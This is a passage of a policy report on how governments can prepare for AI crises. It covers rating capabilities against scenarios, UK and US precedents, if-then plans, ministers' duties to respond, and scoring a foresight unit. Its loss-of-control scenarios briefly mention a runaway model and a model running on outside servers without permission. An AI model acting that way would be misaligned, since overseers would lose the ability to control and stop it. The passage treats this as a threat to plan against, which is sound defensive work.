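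A government following the no-regret rule would choose the crisis team, which helps a little in every scenario. Under the worst-case rule, it would choose the power to shut down data centres because nothing else would stop the agents, even though a shutdown would damage businesses that might not recover for years. A minister who counted only decisive measures would choose the backup systems, which would keep hospitals running through a cyberattack.

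Oddly, none of the rules covers whether the government could put a capability together when it needs it, even though there is no need to spend money now on something that could be improvised later. If officials could assemble a good crisis team in a day, following the no-regret rule would mean spending the budget on a capability that needed no preparation. A unit should first remove from its list everything the government can improvise, and then apply the rules to what is left.

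The name "no-regret" is also too strong. Strictly speaking, a no-regret measure is worth its cost in every scenario considered. The rule counts only the scenarios where a capability helps, so a capability that helped in 20 of 28 scenarios and did severe harm in the other eight would still score 71 per cent. It also leaves out the cost of preparing the capability. The experts at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting in the Capitol used the term more loosely still, for any step that improves preparedness without requiring a confident prediction about AI. Before a unit tells a minister that a measure is no-regret, it should add up the cost of preparation and look for scenarios in which the measure backfires.

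### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tested their method on 13 of the 65 capabilities. They did the rating themselves, with at most two raters per capability. They treat the results as tentative and present them mainly to show what the method can do.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, both forms of coordination, scored highest under nearly every rule. If a fuller study confirmed this, a government could start on coordination before its ministers agreed on how much risk to accept. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which the score for mobilising institutions fell to 4 per cent (one of the library's 28 scenarios) and being able to stop the deployment of an AI system led with 32 per cent (nine scenarios). Coordination seems to help in most crises but rarely to decide the outcome.

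Coordination may also score well because it is vague. Almost any crisis would go a little better if countries worked together, so a rater can easily give "joint action" a 2 for effectiveness. A generous score is harder to justify for a precise capability, such as cutting off a company's servers. The comparison would be fairer if coordination were equally specific, such as British and American officials agreeing within 24 hours to suspend the same model.

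The cheapest steps that follow from the pilot look sensible even if the scores are wrong. Governments could name the institution that would lead in each kind of AI crisis, and check which officials know their counterparts at AI companies, cloud providers and foreign regulators. American officials had failed to settle who would lead in a pandemic before Covid-19. Mengesha and colleagues cite research by Chatham House, a London think tank, which found that governments built networks of such contacts during the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack and the pandemic, when they should have had them already.

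All but one of the 13 capabilities generally needed preparation. The gap was widest for loss of control. In 62 per cent of the pairs matching a loss-of-control scenario with a capability, the government would need the capability but could not improvise it. The figure was 57 per cent for concentration of power, 38 per cent for biology and 36 per cent for cyberattacks, where existing health and security agencies could do part of the work. Scenarios within one class differed from each other about as much as the classes did, so preparing for a single typical cyberattack would miss much of what other cyberattacks would require.

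A small unit could carry out a complete study. Rating 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios means rating 1,820 pairs. If three people each spend 20 minutes on every pair, the work takes 1,820 hours, or about 240 working days. That is slightly less work than one of the large studies that a unit of twelve could carry out. Finding enough outside experts with the time to take part would probably be harder than paying for the study.

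### The American and British precedents

Governments have made such lists for other emergencies. In 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security published its Target Capabilities List, which it derived from 15 National Planning Scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 involved terrorism. The other three were a hurricane, an earthquake and pandemic influenza.

A set like that partly determines the result before anyone rates anything. If every scenario counts equally, a capability that helps only against terrorists can score up to 80 per cent and one that helps only in natural disasters at most 20 per cent, even if the planners don't think terrorism is four times as important. The scenarios also continued to shape the list long after the main threats had changed. The American case shows that a large government can draw up such a list, but there is little evidence on whether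 the list improved later responses.

The same bias would affect an AI unit. In Mengesha and colleagues' scenario library, each of the four threat classes has roughly a quarter of the influence, and falling wages have none. Most of the scenarios also fit Take-Off, the most extreme of the British government's five scenarios for 2030, much better than they fit Slow Burn.

Britain's version is the National Capabilities Assessment, in which the Cabinet Office examines how well departments could respond to emergencies. The 2026 round covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities, according to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). For the first time, a dedicated team supported by the Government Office for Science had the job of challenging the assessment's conclusions, which is a good defence against officials rating their own departments too kindly.

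The results are internal, so outsiders can't tell how the government did. A House of Lords committee was much less confident than the Cabinet Office. In November 2026, the committee found that most resilience plans were out of date and dealt with only one emergency at a time. It wanted to make regular stress tests a legal duty (Raj, 2026, *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report*). It also listed malicious AI activity among the threats that could set off a chain of emergencies (The National, 2026, *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'*).

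Mengesha and colleagues regard the National Capabilities Assessment as Britain's only current way to prepare for a sudden AI crisis. But the assessment tests the government against the reasonable worst-case scenarios from the government's risk planning, which treats AI as a chronic risk. Officials could therefore do well on all 23 capabilities without having considered a runaway model. No department is responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require.

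A foresight unit could do that work, and the timing is good. The Cabinet Office is reviewing how it assesses national risks, partly so that it can consider several scenarios for each risk, and will introduce changes from 2027. A unit with AI scenarios ready by then could ask the Cabinet Office to include them in the next round.

### Signposts with a plan attached

Ministers also need to know when to use the capabilities on the list. For this, AI companies use "if-then commitments", which are promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. The idea was originally meant for states, and it suits them well because a government can agree on its response without agreeing on when that response will be needed.

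Governments need a plan even when companies have made commitments, because companies' thresholds differ and outsiders can't reliably check whether a model has crossed one. Laws that require companies to report incidents, such as California's, also depend on the officials who receive a report being able to act on it.

A government's plan should state who acts, under what legal power and how fast. These two examples are illustrations.

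| If | Who acts | Under what power | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Security Institute confirms that a model is running on outside servers without permission | Technology secretary | A new law, or emergency regulations | Order cloud companies to suspend the accounts within six hours |
| The number of people on payrolls falls by 3 per cent in a year while the economy grows | Chancellor | The wage-insurance bill that officials have already drafted | Bring the bill to Parliament within 30 days |

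Britain already sets out who should act on some other dangers. Its central plan for each catastrophic risk divides the work between the Cabinet Office and the lead department, according to the UK Government's (2025) update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists suggests a coordination hub for AI modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together intelligence from many agencies.

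Legal power usually takes the longest. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets British ministers make temporary emergency regulations, but lawyers would have to establish whether these could force a private company to disconnect a customer, and how quickly. The Cabinet Office has asked for views ahead of a review of the act, so a unit could raise this question now.

Officials must also be able to agree on whether the signpost has been reached. The Federation of American Scientists proposes three: AI that automates research, AI that works alone for long periods, and AI that contributes "meaningfully" to military or strategic decisions. A unit could quantify the first two, but officials could disagree at length about whether the third had happened. Mengesha and colleagues note that uncertainty over where a threshold lies has blocked joint action on climate change.

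Governments can take some steps automatically, such as the emergency spending that RAND recommends, because they are easy to reverse. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes that public bodies tighten or suspend their own use of AI as soon as agreed warning signs appear, and review their rules every three or six months. Xavier has not tested the scheme, but a tax office that suspends an AI tool by mistake can turn it back on the next day.

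### Guesses, long lists and slow change

A sceptical finance minister could object that the whole table is guesswork. Nobody has shut down a country's data centres to stop an AI system, so a 3 for effectiveness is an informed guess at best. The method also can't fully avoid judgements about probability, because counting every scenario equally is itself a judgement, and adding weights brings back the forecasts the method was meant to do without.

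Writing down the reasons before the scores helps another rater see where they disagree. The unit can also change the doubtful ratings one at a time and see whether the choice changes. In the example above, the result of the worst-case rule depends on a single answer. If there were another way to stop the agents, the rule would produce no recommendation. A choice that depends so heavily on one answer needs more research before anyone funds it.

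A foresight unit can replace some guesses with facts. A lawyer can find out how long an emergency order takes to draft, and an exercise can show whether the cloud companies would have someone on duty overnight to carry it out. Deployability is the easiest rating to test this way, and it matters most for deciding what to prepare.

Ministers may also ignore a list of 65 capabilities, much as the EU has not yet carried out most of Mario Draghi's 383 recommendations. Sian Jones of the National Audit Office told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that government is generally much better at responding to emergencies than at preparing for them. It would be better to give ministers three capabilities a year, each with a cost, a deadline and a named official.

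But a short list can leave a response incomplete. In some of the pilot's loss-of-control scenarios, the government needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, and none of the 12 had a substitute. If each had a 90 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance of all 12 working would be only 28 per cent (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). The chance of an adequate response is probably higher, since a weak capability is often better than none. Still, the three capabilities should be ones that work together. The ability to detect a runaway model, the authority to order a shutdown and a list of the companies to call are worth more as a set than the three highest-scoring capabilities from unrelated parts of the table.

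The method's most serious limitation is that it suits sudden crises better than slow social change. Mengesha and colleagues preferred scenarios with a clear trigger or visible harm because these make it easier to say when a crisis begins. A gradual fall in wages, for example, has no clear starting point. In their scenario about winning the race to AGI, none of the capabilities they had rated was indispensable, which they think may mean that an emergency response is the wrong tool for it.

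Britain's older risk method contains a partial solution. Officials using it were supposed to describe a chronic risk as an increase over a stated period, according to a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. A unit could do the same with the earlier tax question by writing a scenario in which labour's share of income falls by two percentage points a year for five years. Raters could then ask what the government needs to be able to do at the end of each year. In the first year it might need reliable quarterly figures on wages and profits, by the third a working wage-insurance scheme, and by the fifth a way to tax the extra profits. If that tax takes four years to set up, officials have to start on it in the first year, when the fall in labour's share still looks like an ordinary fluctuation.

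## Getting findings used and judging whether the unit works

Officials will start work on a new tax early enough only if someone who can order that work receives the unit's finding while deciding what to fund.

### From a finding to a decision

Each study needs a named recipient with the power to act on it. For a study of taxes on AI profits, that would be the chancellor. Before the work starts, the unit should ask the chancellor's office which decision the study is for and when the chancellor will make it, then work back from that date to decide when to start. If the chancellor settles tax measures in October and Treasury officials need three months to cost them, the study has to arrive by the start of July. A large study takes about four months, so the unit has to start by late February.

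Budgets and security reviews are good times to deliver findings because ministers can't put off those decisions. Singapore has a foresight unit inside its finance ministry to build work on the future into other ministries' budgets, according to the School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), a study of eight countries for Britain's Government Office for Science. This gives ministries that want money a reason to read the work.

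The minister's paper should fit on two pages, with the full study behind it. It should give the finding, its probability, and two or three options with a cost and a drafted first instruction, such as a letter asking the tax authority to start measuring AI companies' rents. Doing nothing should be one of the options, with the date after which it would be too late to choose another. Practitioners at a workshop the School held said that policy-makers have no time for complex tools, and that recommendations remain in use after people have forgotten the scenarios.

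Britain already has one path of this kind. Under a charter that Parliament approved in 2015, the Office for Budget Responsibility must report on fiscal risks at least every two years, and the government must respond formally within a year, according to the OBR's *Fiscal risk report* (2017). One of the OBR's warnings closely resembles the problem of shrinking payroll taxes. In an earlier edition of its *Fiscal risks and sustainability report*, the OBR calculated that electric vehicles would cost the Treasury £13 billion a year in lost fuel duty by 2030. The UK government (2025) introduced a new duty on electric vehicles in its 2025 Budget, citing the long-term decline in fuel duty.

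The OBR may not deserve the credit, because the Treasury needed the money and could see for itself that drivers were buying electric cars. But the OBR's warning included a number, was clearly someone's responsibility and had a regular place in the budget process. The weakness of the arrangement is that it is slow. The Treasury published its response to the September 2024 report nine months later, in June 2025, and a study of AI can go badly out of date in that time.

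### What a duty to respond achieves

A duty to respond is a rule that ministers must answer a unit's findings in writing by a set date. For a decade, Wales has had a version with no set date. Its Future Generations Commissioner can review how well a public body takes account of the long term, and make recommendations. The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* requires the body to take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless it has a good reason not to or prefers another course. The body must also publish its response, with reasons for anything it rejects.

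*Fit for the Future?* (2026), a report by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, found that commissioners had used their power to review public bodies only twice in ten years. The Institute of Welsh Affairs told the committee it was unclear whether either review had changed anything. Sophie Howe, the commissioner who carried out both, said that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to make a body act, which a count of reviews would miss. Reviews are also expensive. Ministers fund the commissioner's office, and a change in accounting rules has stopped the office from saving up for reviews. The committee wants the parliament to appoint and fund future commissioners, and wants ministers to consider letting commissioners start legal challenges.

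A much stronger power might not last. Israel had a commissioner for future generations who could delay legislation, but the post lasted only one term. Two researchers cited this example to the Welsh committee as a warning against giving commissioners too much power.

By convention, British ministers also respond to parliamentary committees within two months. Researchers at University College London studied seven House of Commons committees between 1997 and 2010. The government accepted about 40 per cent of their recommendations and carried out a similar share, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *The impact of house of commons select committees*. Even recommendations for significant policy changes succeeded about a third of the time. These rates are respectable, although some of the changes might have happened anyway.

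Ministers often miss the deadline for replying to committee reports. The housing department was late in answering all seven reports that its committee published in 2022–23, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Levelling Up Committee calls for formal review over “egregiously overdue” responses*. Replies can also be incomplete. In 2021 a House of Lords committee examined how the pandemic had sped up automation and remote work, and what this would mean in the long term. The government's reply ignored a third of the committee's 24 recommendations, according to Wired-Gov's *Lords COVID-19 Committee disappointed at Government’s engagement with their work* (2021).

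The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, does far better. Departments accept nearly 90 per cent of its recommendations. Public administration researchers Elston and Zhang followed 524 actions that departments had accepted in the early 2010s, and departments reported 93.7 per cent of them as done by late 2020. The National Audit Office investigates for the committee, the Treasury supports it, and each department's top civil servant is personally responsible for the department's spending. The Treasury also publishes regular progress reports, so an unfinished action stays visible for years.

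But departments decide for themselves whether they have carried out a recommendation. The health department accepted a recommendation on complaints about social care, moved its target date three times, and then recorded the action as complete without setting up the appeal system it had promised. Elston and Zhang also found that departments were quickest to change internal management and guidance, and slowest to complete requests for research and data, the kind of request a foresight unit would often make.

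The draft mandate for a unit of twelve requires ministers to answer each study but sets no deadline. The unit publishes each study 60 days after ministers receive it, so their answer should be due that day and appear beside the study. For every recommendation, the answer should name a responsible official, a completion date and the evidence that would prove completion. If ministers miss the deadline, the unit can publish the study with a note saying so. A year later, the national auditor should check what happened, since departments have an incentive to judge their own progress generously.

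Someone in parliament must also check whether ministers reply. In 2024 the committee of MPs who chair the other Commons committees called for a Committee for the Future to do this (UK Parliament, *Urgent reform of Whitehall culture required to improve strategic decision making*, 2024). The government refused in April 2025, arguing that existing committees were enough (Beyond the Vote, *Promoting national strategy*, 2025). A British unit would therefore do well to send its log of replies to the Public Accounts Committee, which already knows how to pursue a department.

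Ministers' duty to respond should cover few recommendations. Welsh councils complained that preparing an assessment and a plan took nearly half of each five-year planning cycle. If each of the unit's six studies a year contained three recommendations, ministers would have to answer 18 a year, which is manageable and few enough for outsiders to check.

### What to publish and what to hold back

Publishing a draft lets outsiders correct a study before ministers rely on it. A New Zealand law of 2020 required departments to publish briefings on long-term trends, risks and policy options at least every three years. NZCCSS's *Long-term Insights Briefings* (2025), a guide from a council of church social services, explains that each department asked for public comments twice, first on its choice of topic and then on a draft, before a parliamentary committee examined the result. Comments on the topic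 are particularly useful because the department can still change its question before spending months on it.

Public briefings can still lose political support. The version of a bill that MPs debated in March 2026 proposed replacing the 34 departmental briefings with one from the prime minister's department, according to RNZ (2026), New Zealand's public broadcaster. The bill became law in June. A Cabinet is more likely to read one briefing than 34, but a single office that serves the prime minister can more easily leave out an awkward subject.

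The best argument for confidentiality is that it helps officials speak candidly. An official who admits that a department has no plan for mass layoffs may be less open next time if the admission appears in a newspaper. The unit can protect such officials by reporting that the plan is missing without naming the source.

Forecasts can also cause harm by alarming people. Suppose the unit published a one-in-three chance that AI would put a particular call-centre company out of business within two years. Banks might stop lending to the company, and it could fail because of the forecast. The unit could instead publish the risk for the whole industry, describe the help available to its workers, and name the company only to ministers. It should not understate a probability to keep people calm, because readers who found out would distrust its reassuring findings too.

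Outsiders can't check secret forecasts, but the unit could deposit them with the national auditor on the day it makes them. The auditor would score the forecasts later and publish their average score without revealing the contents.

### How little the comparative research shows

The School of International Futures found that seven of the eight countries it studied had a central foresight unit and that visible champions often mattered. The most successful systems also published a small number of regular reports and involved policy-makers in the work. No country did everything the School recommends, and the School describes the evidence on foresight's effects as limited. Its interviewees valued foresight but found it hard to link a particular policy change to a particular piece of foresight work.

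The School chose its countries partly because their foresight already seemed influential. It did not compare them with countries that do little foresight, so it can't show which of the chosen countries' habits made a difference. It mentions that Singapore recovered faster and more fully than other nations from the global financial crisis, but Singapore also had large public savings. The School advises governments and other organisations on foresight for a living, which is another reason for caution.

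The OECD's *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance in Practice* (2022) gives examples of both formal arrangements, such as committees and laws, and a habit of foresight within existing institutions. The examples can give a founder ideas, but they are not tests of what works.

The 2024 Commons inquiry also recommended connecting foresight analysis clearly to decisions. Its agreement with the School of International Futures is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the inquiry's two specialist advisers wrote about the inquiry for the School in *Politicians, Future Generations and protecting Democracy*. Nobody has shown with a proper comparison that a foresight unit improves a government's decisions, so a new unit has to collect evidence about its own effect from its first day.

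### Scoring the unit's forecasts

The Brier score measures how close a set of probabilities came to what happened. For each forecast, a reviewer writes 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtracts this from the probability, and squares the difference. The score is the average of the squares, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

Suppose the unit gave a probability of 0.2 that unemployment would pass 6 per cent by December, 0.7 that a large accountancy firm would cut its graduate intake, and 0.9 that the tax authority would start using AI agents. Unemployment stayed lower and the other two events happened. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, which average about 0.047. Someone who always said 0.5 would score 0.25.

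The score rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. An analyst who believes 0.7 but says 0.9 to get a minister's attention should expect to score 0.04 worse.

A low score can still be easy to get. If an event happens in 2 per cent of years, an analyst who forecasts 2 per cent every year will have an average score of about 0.02 without understanding its causes. The reviewer should therefore check whether the unit scores better on the same questions than a cheap alternative, such as past frequencies or one of the AI systems that now forecast about as well as professionals. If it doesn't, the unit should use the alternative and give its forecaster other work.

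Small differences between forecasters' scores may be luck. If the gap between two forecasters' scores typically varies by about 0.2 from one question to the next, their average gap over 100 separate questions is uncertain by about 0.02 (0.2 ÷ √100). A lead of 0.01 after a year of such questions would therefore be very weak evidence that one forecaster is better than the other.

A warning that prevents the problem also worsens the unit's Brier score. Suppose the unit gives a 0.6 chance that the backlog of tribunal appeals will double. The justice minister responds by hiring more judges, the backlog stays level, and the forecast gets a poor score of 0.36. To avoid this, the unit should make one forecast for if ministers act and another for if they don't, and the reviewer should score only the one whose condition came true.

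None of this can settle whether the unit is right about 2035, because the reviewer can only score the milestones that should come first.

### A log of what changed

Forecasting is only a small part of the unit's work, so a reviewer also needs a log of decisions that changed, plans the unit tested, and questions it dropped. These entries are invented.

| Entry | Before the unit's work | Afterwards | Who confirms it |
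|---|---|---|---|
| Decision changed | The tax authority was about to sign a 15-year contract for a payroll-tax system | It signed for seven years, with the right to leave after four | The official who signed |
| Plan tested | Lawyers needed nine days to draft an order suspending cloud accounts | They can complete a prepared draft in six hours | An observer at the exercise |
| Question dropped | The unit planned to study AI companions in schools | The education department had already begun a good study | The department's chief scientist |

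The unit has an interest in claiming credit, so the recipient should write down what they intend to do before a study begins, and the auditor should ask them privately afterwards what changed and why. Some recipients will credit the study out of politeness, and others will forget that they ever held a different view, but the written record makes both easier to spot. The log should also include the questions the unit dropped, because they show whether its head can stop work that has lost its purpose.

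The share of recommendations that ministers accept is a poor measure of whether a unit works, because a unit can raise it by asking for less, for example by recommending only new working groups.

Avoided harm is harder to record than a changed contract. If a government prepares wage insurance and the layoffs never come, critics can call the preparation a waste. If the layoffs come and the scheme opens on time, most claimants will keep up with their rent, and few voters will notice the harm it prevented. In either case, a reviewer judging the unit would have to know what would have happened without it.

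Readiness is easier to measure. The reviewer can compare how long a response would have taken before the unit's work with how long it takes now, and check the new figure in a timed exercise. If the unit says that its draft bill cuts the time needed to launch wage insurance from 18 months to 5, officials can rehearse hiring, payments and checks on claimants, though not the votes in parliament. A failed rehearsal shows that the unit's claim was wrong, but the exercise can't establish whether the scheme will ever be needed.

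Choosing questions by lottery would provide better evidence. Suppose the head has six questions of about equal importance each year and staff for only three. If the head picks three at random each year, after five years there will be 15 questions that the unit studied and 15 that it didn't. An assessor who didn't know which questions the unit had studied could then rate how well prepared the government was for each. The groups would be small, but because they were chosen at random, a large difference between them would be hard to attribute to anything but the unit's work.

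### Early signs of failure

Most of the ways a unit fails are visible within a year. The thresholds below are starting points that a founder can adjust.

| Sign | When to act | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Vacant posts | A third of posts stay empty for six months | Borrow staff from departments and inform parliament |
| No meetings with decision-makers | The head hasn't met a minister or top official for three months | Give the head a regular place on the Cabinet committee's agenda |
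| Only agreeable findings | No study in a year has contradicted a minister's plans | Pay outside critics to write the opposing case |
| Urgent work crowds out long-term work | It takes more than a fifth of staff time for six months | Refuse requests, or ask the department that makes them to lend staff |
| Reports without owners | A recommendation has no named official after 60 days | Ask the Cabinet committee to assign it or reject it publicly |

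Participants in the School's workshop described governments giving foresight units so many other jobs that the units stopped doing foresight. Only time records will show this early, because staff who spent all month on a minister's speech will still feel busy and useful.

Findings that agree with ministers' views are harder to judge, since ministers are sometimes right. The reviewer should look at how the unit reached its findings. If the first draft was critical and the final version wasn't, the file should contain new evidence that explains the change. It is a bad sign if the file shows only a meeting with the minister's advisers.

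Some fixes can hide the underlying problem. For example, borrowed staff will fill vacancies, but if good people keep refusing permanent jobs, the reviewer should ask them why.

### A review date and grounds for closure

The founder should schedule the first full review for three years after the unit opens. A review after one year could easily lead to a useful unit being closed by mistake. If each study has a one-in-four chance of changing a decision, a unit that finishes six studies a year has an 18 per cent chance of changing no decisions in its first year (0.75⁶), but only about a 0.6 per cent chance over three years (0.75¹⁸). The true chances are higher because one uninterested minister can ignore every study, but three years without changing a decision would still be strong evidence that something was wrong.

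The national auditor could lead the review with the head of a foreign foresight unit and someone who doubted the unit's value from the start. They should publish their report, and ministers should answer it within 60 days. Ministers should be required to publish a decision on whether to keep the unit. If it closed automatically at three years, its staff would spend the third year campaigning to survive. If it continued automatically, nobody would have a reason to read the review carefully.

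The founder should write down the grounds for closure before anyone has a job to defend:

- No recipient can name a decision that changed or a plan that improved because of the unit's work.
- Another body now answers the same questions at least as well.
- Ministers have left most studies unanswered for a year, and neither a new recipient nor a move within government has helped.
- The unit has repeatedly changed findings to please ministers or companies.

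A unit can do excellent work and still meet the third condition. Parliament may then want to take over the unit, but the government shouldn't keep paying for advice it refuses to read.

A government should not close the unit because no disaster has occurred, because a single forecast was wrong or because a study was unwelcome. A new government may close it for its own reasons, but a minister who argues, as Margaret Thatcher did in 1983, that others already do the work should have to name the official who will take over each open question.

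Closing the unit should take about three months, during which the staff would give each unfinished plan to a named department and deposit the draft laws, the log and the unresolved forecasts with the Government Office for Science or its equivalent. The auditor can go on scoring those forecasts for years at almost no cost, and a later government that wants a new unit can see how good the old one was.
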